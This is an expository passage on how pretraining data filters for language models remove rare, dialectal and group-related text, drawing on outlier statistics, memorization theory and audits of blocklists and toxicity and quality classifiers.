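A few very bad documents can't move a median far, so they can't keep one another from being detected, as bad readings can under Chauvenet's rule. But the developer chooses in advance what share to discard. Seo and colleagues discarded half, and their filter would remove half of even a flawless corpus, whereas Anscombe's cut for a 2% premium removes 0.17% of good readings.

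A surveyor with a few dozen readings can't spare many of them, but developers often have more text than they can train on, so discarding one page makes room for another. Seo and colleagues took 6.3 billion tokens from Dolma, which had already been through other filters, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of several selections of about three billion tokens. They averaged the results of 20 tests on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. The prior-based selection scored 9.2, a perplexity filter's selection 8.2 and a random selection 5.8. Counting words for the prior-based filter took 15 minutes, while the perplexity filter took 216 GPU-hours. When the prior-based filter kept about 82% of the text instead of half, the score was 8.8, and when it kept a quarter, the score was 6.2. All of these scores are close to guessing, so they are weak evidence about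 large models, but they suggest that a filter can discard much ordinary text and still help.

The random selection did best on one group of tests, symbolic problems such as arithmetic and puzzles with brackets. It scored 13.2, against 11.1 for the prior-based filter and 7.9 for the perplexity filter. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the filters removing code and mathematics, which are a small part of Dolma and have different word statistics from prose.

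They also mixed Chinese Wikipedia articles into the English corpus. When the Chinese text was 1% of the size of the English, nearly all of it fell among the most extreme 10% of documents. At 20%, about a tenth of it did, as would happen by chance. For Turkish, the share fell from 50% to 20% over the same range. Seo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a model can't learn a language from a handful of pages, which are then just noise. That is a fair argument about a whole language, but the Chinese articles were equally well written in both mixtures, and the filter rejected them in one because there were few of them. That makes them different from a miscopied number, which is wrong however many others resemble it.

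Rare technical terms did less harm. When Seo and colleagues inserted seven invented rare words into typical passages of 512 tokens, only 2% of the passages left the middle half of the corpus, compared with a third when they inserted nine. Wikipedia articles use their own title about once in a passage of that length, so an obscure name alone is unlikely to get a page removed. But the test began with very typical passages, and a poem or a technical manual may start much nearer the cutoff.

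### A central value and a whole distribution

Anscombe limited his paper to observations meant for estimating "location parameters of some sort", such as an average, and excluded those meant for measuring dispersion. This restriction matters a great deal for text. Suppose an investigator discards everyone whose height is more than 3.14 standard deviations from the mean. The mean barely moves, because the losses at the two ends roughly cancel. But anyone who uses the remaining data to estimate how many people are that tall will get zero, however large the sample.

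A language model is in the second position, because it learns how probable every kind of text is. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of a document and $q(x)$ the probability the model gives it. Training lowers the average of $-\ln q(x)$ over the corpus, which is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. If a filter keeps document $x$ with probability $k(x)$, training aims instead at

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,k(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,k(x')}.$$

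Text that the filter always removes has a target probability of zero, however much data the developer collects. A model can still produce some of it by combining what it learned from other text.

Anscombe also assumed that spurious readings occur independently of one another and of what the correct readings would have been. Neither assumption holds for text. One faulty program can garble a whole website, and software that transcribes scanned pages is likely to make more mistakes with old print than with new.

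The filter's mistakes are also concentrated in certain kinds of text. Seo and colleagues trained a quality classifier in a common way, using ordinary web pages as the bad examples and mostly questions and answers as the good ones. The classifier gave many well-written news reports a 0% chance of being good text, and gave a meaningless string of code-like symbols a 100% chance. A likely reason for the low news scores is that news was common among the bad examples and almost absent from the good ones. Text in a dialect that the good examples lack could get low scores for the same reason.

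### What unequal removal does to a small group

Suppose a group's writing makes up a share $p$ of the corpus. The filter removes a share $r$ of the group's documents and a share $s$ of everyone else's. What survives is $p(1-r)$ from the group and $(1-p)(1-s)$ from the others, so the group's new share is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-s)}.$$

If $r$ and $s$ are equal, the group's share stays the same even if the filter discards 90% of the corpus. With $p = 1\%$, $r = 40\%$ and $s = 5\%$, the share falls to about 0.63%. The filter multiplies the ratio of the group's text to everyone else's by $(1-r)/(1-s)$, which is 0.63 here, and each further filter with the same rates multiplies it by that factor again. After three such filters, the group's share would be about 0.25%.

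The effect on rare facts can be more drastic. Suppose a fact appears in exactly three documents and the filter removes each one independently. The table gives the chance that a given number of the documents survive.

| Documents left | Removal rate 40% | Removal rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0.7% |
| None | 6.4% | 0.0125% |

The higher removal rate is eight times the lower one, but it makes the fact 512 times as likely to disappear, because all three documents must be removed and each is eight times as likely to be. This calculation assumes that the filter removes each document independently, which is optimistic. If the three documents share a website or a style, the filter may keep or remove them together, and the chance of losing the fact could be as high as 40%.

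Filtering leaves more facts with a single document than it removes entirely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower limit on how often a pretrained model invents answers about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which it can't work out from a pattern. The limit depends on the share of these facts that occur exactly once in the training data. A filter that cuts the number of documents containing a fact from three to one therefore adds to the facts that a model is likely to get wrong, although it also deletes some facts that already had only one document.

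### Feldman's case for memorising rare examples

Jevons thought that discarding a divergent number might mean discarding the clue to a discovery. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes a related argument mathematically for classification, in which a program learns to label examples. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, defined by species, angle and background. Most of these are rare, and some will appear exactly once in a data set. If nothing else in the data reveals the label of such an example, the program can label it correctly only by memorising it.

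The benefit of memorising the example depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the subpopulation's frequency is about $1/n$, memorising the example lowers the error rate on new data by about $1/n$, but if it is far rarer, there is almost no benefit. Feldman's central point is that one example isn't enough to determine which case applies, so a program has to memorise the useless examples too to benefit from the useful ones.

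His theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

$$\text{error} \geq \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{once-seen examples the program gets wrong}),$$

where both the error and the number of examples are averages over possible data sets. The factor $\tau_1$ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

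Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, and $E$ averages over the frequencies it could have before anyone sees the data. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples come from subpopulations that appear only once in the data, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, about five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. With ten classes, the best possible program has an error rate of about 15%, and a program that doesn't memorise these examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher.

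In this model, deleting an example before training does at least as much harm as failing to memorise it, so the theorem counts against filters that reject whatever is rare. But the theorem assumes that a label is more likely to be right than wrong. A mislabelled example from a common subpopulation is better ignored, because the other examples there reveal the correct label. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can hurt when errors are frequent, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical data sets. A developer can also recognise a page of garbled symbols by reading it, without a second example, so the argument is strongest for text that is odd but readable.

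Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of a data set, and compared how often networks labelled an image correctly when they had trained on it and when they hadn't. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gap was at least 0.3 for about 32% of the images. Removing all of these memorised images from training lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. Losing the memorised images did more harm even though they included mislabelled images as well as unusual ones, but only about 1.3 times as much.

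Feldman and Zhang also found that for 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, at least one memorised training image had a substantial effect. For 1,298 of them, only one did. This supports the theory's claim that a single example can represent a whole subpopulation, though the evidence comes from labelled photographs, not text.

### How many documents a fact needs

The early evidence for language models comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). The paper estimates how much training text was relevant to a question by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The count is rough, since only a third of the matching documents the researchers checked contained enough to answer the question. Even so, the accuracy of BLOOM, a model with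 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with ten matching documents to above 55% on questions with ten thousand. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with few matching documents, so those questions weren't simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues then tested the effect of removing documents. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, and trained it again. These documents made up about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, since the first model could seldom answer them anyway. For a model of that size, a filter that removed the last three documents about an obscure fact would usually have done no measurable damage.

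Filtering out rare text can take more from a larger model, because larger models learn more from it. Extrapolating from BLOOM's results, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times BLOOM's size, to answer rare questions with good accuracy. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial tasks into Dolma at controlled frequencies and trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on it. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In a small model, training on common text overwrites what the model has just learned from a rare example before the next one arrives. Spacing the examples further apart also made a task harder to learn, even when the total number of examples stayed the same. A filter that removes some of the text on a subject leaves fewer examples and longer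 gaps between them, and both make the subject harder to learn.

Huang and colleagues also analysed a simplified network with room for $N$ features. The best such network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility,

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$ and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much feature $j$ contributes to it. If a filter cuts a group's share from 1% to 0.63%, it cuts the utility of everything specific to that group by the same proportion, and some features may drop out of the top $N$. A larger network has a lower cutoff and may keep them.

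Models much stronger than BLOOM still do better on common subjects than on rare ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts about obscure entities and 39% of those about popular ones. Its precision stayed near 75% or above, so with obscure entities it mostly left facts out instead of inventing them. GPT-5 did make more errors about rare entities in the long answers tested in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), with factuality scores of 0.50–0.63, compared with 0.74–0.88 for common ones.

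Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a formula to this pattern. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than 50, and checked the references automatically. The accuracy of the references followed

$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma,$$

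where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. Model size and topic size together explained 60% of the variation among 16 models.

In a straight-line version of the fit, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that slope also described the effect of filtering, removing 40% of the text on a topic would lower quality by less than 0.02. This is a loose extrapolation, because $S$ is the number of published works, not training documents, and a comparison between topics doesn't prove what removal would do. But it suggests that removing some of the text on a well-covered subject does little harm, and that the danger is in losing facts that appear in only a few documents.

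The number of documents also only partly explains recall. *Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicted recall better by also measuring how distinctive a pairing is. By its account, a model remembers NVIDIA's headquarters more easily than Apple's because "Apple" appears in many unrelated contexts. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learn some facts with ten mentions or fewer and forget some with more than a thousand.

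### Removing true text on purpose

A developer may have good reason to discard accurate text, for example so that a model with limited capacity retains more of the rest. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that a model recalls fewer facts than it could hold when its training data contain more information than it has room for. The method it proposes removes some facts and evens out how often the others appear. With this method, a model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities from Wikipedia as it did with ordinary training, and matched a model ten times its size.

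Safety filters are meant to change what a model learns, not to improve an estimate. A developer who removes accurate papers on dangerous pathogens accepts that the filtered corpus will be a worse sample of what people write. Peirce's and Chauvenet's calculations can't justify removing the papers, because they test whether a reading is likely to be a mistake, and these papers contain no mistakes that matter. But Glaisher's objection to discarding good observations doesn't show that removing them is wrong, because he wanted to estimate a true value, and a developer may prefer a model that doesn't know some true things.

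Anscombe's comparison with insurance still helps if the developer replaces variance with a measure that suits the purpose. The premium is then what the model loses on harmless subjects and in its treatment of the people whose writing the filter removes. The protection is the reduction in harm, and the danger is how often someone would use an unfiltered model to cause that harm. But a filter's average premium can be small even when nearly all of it falls on one group. In the example above, the filter removes 5.35% of the whole corpus but 40% of the small group's writing.

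## Whose text do the filters remove?

A filter can remove what members of a group write, or what anyone writes about them. A model can learn about African American English from a plumber's blog that never mentions race, while a news report on same-sex marriage is about gay people whoever wrote it. Researchers can find mentions of a group by searching for words and names. Authorship is harder to determine because web pages rarely name their authors, so researchers infer it from dialect, location or an "about me" page.

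### C4's blocklist

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied both kinds of loss in C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They rebuilt the corpus with every filter except the list of obscene words, which showed what the list alone had removed. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but these contained 21% of the tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

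A program sorted 100,000 of the blocked documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The remaining 69% could still include harmful documents, since the program would put a racist rant about an election in a political cluster.

To study mentions, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 sets of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each they calculated

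$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{mentioned and blocked})}{P(\text{mentioned})\,P(\text{blocked})},$$

which is zero if the blocklist removes pages with the mention as often as other pages, and positive if it removes them more often. Words for sexual orientation had the highest values. The researchers then read a random sample of 50 blocked documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the blocked pages in the sample were thus the kind the list was meant to catch, though with so few pages the true shares could easily be ten points higher or lower.

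Dialect served as a proxy for who wrote each document. An existing classifier estimated which variety of English each document most resembled. It had been trained on 60 million tweets matched to census data on the places the tweets came from.

| Most likely variety | Removal rate |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

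By the formula in the last section, these rates cut the ratio of African American English to white-aligned English by 38%. The classifier assigned 97.8% of documents in the finished corpus to white-aligned English and 0.07% to African American English.

But a classifier built for tweets may not work on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics, to judge 1,054 C4 texts that the same classifier had labeled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50–60% likely to be African American English, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or of performers such as Lil Wayne. Much of the text used to calculate the 42% figure was therefore probably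 not African American English, and the removal rate for real African American English could be higher or lower.

The direction of the effect still seems right. Deas and colleagues used a separate program to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 were rarer in C4 with the blocklist than without it, even though the blocklist doesn't target grammar.

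### How a classifier learns to associate a group with abuse

A blocklist removes pages containing words that someone chose, but a toxicity classifier can learn to penalize particular words without anyone intending it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes classifiers that Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled toxic or not. An early version gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man".

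The cause was in the labelled comments. About 9.6% of all comments were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment with a particular word was toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{"gay"}) = \frac{P(\text{"gay"} \mid \text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{"gay"})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58.$$

The same calculation for other words gives very different results. The published frequencies are rounded, so the last column is approximate.

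| Word | Share of toxic comments that contain it | Share of all comments that contain it | Chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

If a classifier's training data contains few harmless uses of "gay", it makes fewer training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of abuse. It then does the same in text where the word is nearly always harmless. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to provide more harmless examples of the words most skewed toward abuse. They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by putting different identity words into the same templates. The chance that the classifier scored a toxic sentence above a harmless one rose from 0.952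 to 0.960, and its performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The fix took little work, but it works only for words that the developer thinks to balance.

Some of the bias against dialect comes from the labels used to train classifiers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that signs of African American English correlated with toxic labels in several widely used sets of tweets. Classifiers trained on those sets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to label it offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets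 of labelled tweets.

Toxicity labels also depend on who assigns them. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), later work by Sap's group found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

These findings are about tweets and comments, and mostly about older classifiers. But in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) still found bias against African American English expressions in most of the tools they tested, on interviews as well as social media. Developers also still filter pretraining data with classifiers of this type. Dolma used one trained on comments that Jigsaw had collected. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, trained their own and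 removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores (*Apertus*, 2025). If such a classifier gives text in a dialect toxicity scores that are too high, the filter will remove harmless text even from a corpus with little abuse.

### African American English in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues used a dialect classifier to count documents in African American English in 12 open corpora. The share was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, 0.03% in FineWeb, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. In C4, the count fell from 447,032 documents without the blocklist to 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. This is close to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues found, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both studies used the same classifier.

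Even the lightly filtered collection has very little of the dialect, so filters can explain only part of its absence. People use African American English mostly in speech and on social media, and a web crawl contains little of either. The little dialect text it contains is often a poor sample. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and some came from companies imitating the style to sell things. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out in C4 shared runs of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics.

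C4's blocklist did remove many texts that the annotators considered stereotyped or unfit for a model to produce. They also judged 29% of the surviving texts unfit and 25% stereotyped, but they agreed little about which ones. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.19 on fitness and slightly below zero on stereotypes.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters, including toxicity, quality and language classifiers, on 235,490 texts from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American English than to white mainstream English, which made them more likely to remove it. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, so using formal writing as the standard doesn't always make a filter penalize the dialect.

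This result is weaker than it looks. The test used only texts whose dialect label had a probability of at least 80% from the classifier, and in C4 fewer than a third of the texts labelled African American English at that threshold had any feature of the dialect. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the supposed African American English was lists, lyrics and advertising, which there may be good reason to filter out. The texts labelled African American English were also about a third shorter on average than the white mainstream ones, and many filters give short texts lower scores.

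Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on text of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations in African American English than tweets or hip hop lyrics, so the type of text matters even within the dialect. But the test included no matching conversations between white speakers, so it can't measure how differently the filters treat the two groups' speech.

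### Quality filters and the writer's background

Quality filters can also favour some writers over others, even though they don't look for abuse. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Its score is the estimated probability that a text belongs to the first group. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, whose locations they could match to census data.

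A school's average score rose by about one percentage point with each doubling of local home values, each 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, each 14-point increase in the share of people living in urban areas, and each quadrupling of the school's size. Together, the fitted coefficients put a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees about 11 points above a school of the same size in an entirely rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

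Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The comparison of schools didn't control for topic, so some of the difference between schools may come from what their students write about.

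Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality to test whether it favors wealthier schools simply because their students write better. Scores didn't differ significantly between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. For 12,100 English-language test essays, the scores correlated only weakly with examiners' marks, at 0.12, and depended far more on which question the candidate had to answer. Prize-winning poems and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. The filter seems to measure how closely a text resembles news and encyclopedias, and students at some schools write more in that style than students at others.

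The newspapers all used one website template, and a postcode describes a neighbourhood rather than an author. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves. They found 10.3 million websites with a page about the owner, extracted the owner's occupation, interests and country from it, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Six were quality filters and four detected whether a page was in English. The table gives the extremes for the rules of thumb from DeepMind's Gopher.

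| | Lowest removal rate | Highest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Occupation or role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

Designers and photographers show their work in pictures, and online shops list products, so their pages contain little prose to learn from. Removing these pages therefore harms a language model less than the removal rates suggest. Topic also explains much of how the quality classifiers scored pages. When Lucy and colleagues used a filter like GPT-3's to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and estate agents lost 23%, while newspaper correspondents lost the smallest share.

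Pages by people in less prestigious occupations got lower scores from the quality classifiers, but the relationship was small, and a country's GDP had no significant relationship with its scores. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'.

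The geographical gaps were clearest in the language detectors. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but full of local names, which led CLD2 to misclassify them, and others gave the same content in two languages. All four detectors still gave pages from Asia the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. The real gap may be larger, because their collection included only pages that had already passed a lenient test for English. They also tested each filter separately, whereas developers run several in sequence.

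### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied people whom web pages mention by name. They first searched 55 technical reports on language models for descriptions of how developers had kept harmful text out of the training data. They found eight approaches: using only trusted sources, collecting pages that users had recommended, quality filters, toxicity classifiers, word lists and other rules, lists of banned addresses, human selection, and unspecified internal safety policies. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no approach. Developers had disclosed more a few years earlier, and had since shifted their attention to post-training. Dolma's developers were unusual in checking their toxicity classifier on different dialects.

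Stranisci and Hardmeier then compared seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program picked out personal names, which the researchers matched to Wikipedia pages and then to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and place of birth. They sorted the people into four groups, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. On average, a sample mentioned these people 128,000 times, and two-thirds of the mentions were of Western men. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

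| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
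| Quality classifier, pages popular on Reddit as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters aimed at harmful text consistently remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. The evidence is strong for the blocklist and two of the toxicity classifiers, which removed mentions of Western women at two to four times the rate for Western men. The difference is negligible for Perspective API, since it flagged only 459 sentences. HateBase removed mentions of post-colonial men slightly more often than mentions of Western women.

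The quality filters did the opposite, and they removed far more text. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. C4's blocklist would lower that to 21.2%, while the quality classifier based on Reddit links would raise it to 24.7%. Using both would probably leave women with a larger share of mentions than in the raw crawl. Stranisci and Hardmeier set this result aside because quality filters don't detect harm. Their figures support that point, since the Reddit-based classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those other filters had flagged as harmful.

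Part of the gender gap comes from pornography. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actor more often than any other occupation, though it wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. For men, the removed occupations were much the same as those in the unfiltered text. Other removals look like mistakes. The most common match on C4's word list was "dick", which is also a man's first name, and HateBase's most common matches included "married to".

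The method covers only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, which has more men than women and more Westerners than people from elsewhere. The rates for the word lists and toxicity classifiers count single sentences, but C4's blocklist removes whole pages, so it removes more mentions than the table's rates imply.

### When the removed text is abuse

A filter that works well will remove many mentions of any group that attracts a lot of abuse. Suppose that a share $a$ of the pages that mention a group is abusive, and that the filter catches a share $R$ of the abusive pages and wrongly removes a share $F$ of the harmless ones. The removal rate for pages that mention the group is then

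$$r = aR + (1-a)F.$$

The table applies this to three invented groups.

| Group | Abusive share, $a$ | Abusive pages caught, $R$ | Harmless pages removed, $F$ | Removal rate, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely abused | 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Often abused | 20% | 90% | 1% | 18.8% |
| Rarely abused, but its name raises the score | 2% | 90% | 17.3% | 18.8% |

The removal rate is the same for the last two groups, but almost all the text removed about the often abused group is abusive, while the misjudged group loses a sixth of the harmless text about it. An audit has to measure $F$ to tell the two apart, which requires someone to read the text. Dodge and colleagues did this for only 50 pages, and Stranisci and Hardmeier compared removal rates without judging whether each removal was right.

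Some experiments avoid the problem by holding the text constant. Dixon and colleagues put different identity words into the same harmless sentences, so abuse can't explain why the scores differed. Sap et al. found that annotators labeled the same tweets differently when told the tweets' dialect. These experiments show that the bias is real, but they don't measure how much harmless text a pretraining filter removes because of it.

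The reply is also weaker for text by a group than for text about it. Abuse of gay people has to refer to them somehow, but writing in African American English doesn't indicate contempt for its speakers. Davidson and colleagues warned that classifiers biased against the dialect may discriminate against people who are often the targets of abuse. Of the audits described here, only the one by Dodge and colleagues measured text by groups and text about them separately. Gururangan, Lucy, Deas and their respective colleagues studied the writers or their dialect, and Stranisci and Hardmeier studied mentions of groups.

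For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The 88.5% is not an estimate of how often the filters are wrong across a whole crawl, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which different systems disagreed, and flags on those sentences are more likely to be mistaken than the average flag.

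The paper also reports that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, C4's blocklist flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% for cisgender people, and 61% of those that mentioned women, compared with 47% for men. Because these rates leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show which group loses a larger share of its sentences. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another, and the blocklist flags all 10 of the first but only 50 of the second. The blocklist's rate is then 100% for the first group, which loses 1% of its sentences, and 50% for the second, which loses 10%.

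Even careful readers don't always agree on what a filter should remove. The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but most answers were "keep", so their agreement beyond chance was only 0.46. Some of their reasons also conflicted. They favoured keeping an escort agency's advertisement so that sex workers would not disappear from the data, and removing a webcam site's advertisement because it objectified them.

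## Do models trained on filtered data treat rare groups differently?

Filters can remove much more of one group's writing than another's, but this doesn't show how a model trained on the remaining text will behave. To find out, researchers have to train one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, then compare how they handle the group's language. Few have done this because each model has to be trained from scratch. The most direct experiment on dialect dates from 2021.

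### Models trained on filtered versions of C4

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained four versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained one on C4 without further filtering, though C4's blocklist had already removed many pages. For the other three, they scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. These thresholds are very strict, since only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more.

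The filters did reduce toxic output. Given a harmless prompt, the ordinary model had a 44% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, according to Perspective API. The strictest filter reduced that chance to 17%.

The researchers measured how well the models predicted text by their loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A rise of 0.1 in the loss means about 10% higher perplexity. The strictest filter raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.52 on the most toxic documents in C4, as intended, and from 2.30 to 2.47 on the least toxic ones. Overall, the model trained on this filtered data predicted text about as well as an ordinary model a third of its size. The mildest filter raised the loss on the least toxic documents by only 0.03.

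Filtering raised the loss more for some groups than for others. The ordinary model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Before filtering, the loss was lower on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering raised the loss most on the sentences about Hispanic Americans. On tweets, the ordinary model's loss was 5.53 for African American English and 4.77 for white-aligned English (perplexities of about 252 and 118), and filtering widened that gap. A likely cause is that Perspective API scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones.

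This is good evidence that a toxicity filter can make a model worse at a group's language, but it doesn't show how large the effect is with ordinary filters. The developers of Apertus removed 5% of documents for toxicity, while the mildest filter in this experiment removed 15%. The experiment also had no control model trained on a random 22% of C4, so some of the extra loss on unusual text could come from having less text of every kind, although Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that the smaller corpora caused overfitting.

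### What loss can miss

A model can have nearly the same loss as another and still behave very differently toward a group. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter on a model's output. Suppose the filter rejects nearly everything the model writes about a group and lets a document through with probability $\epsilon$. The probability of such a document falls by at most a factor of $\epsilon$, so for a document of $n$ tokens

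$$\text{increase in loss per token} \leq \frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}.$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and a document of 1,000 tokens, the increase is at most 0.018. The model would almost never write about the group, but its loss would barely change. The same could happen with a model trained on filtered data if it learned to imitate that filtered output. A small gap in loss therefore doesn't rule out bias, though a large gap is a sign of it.

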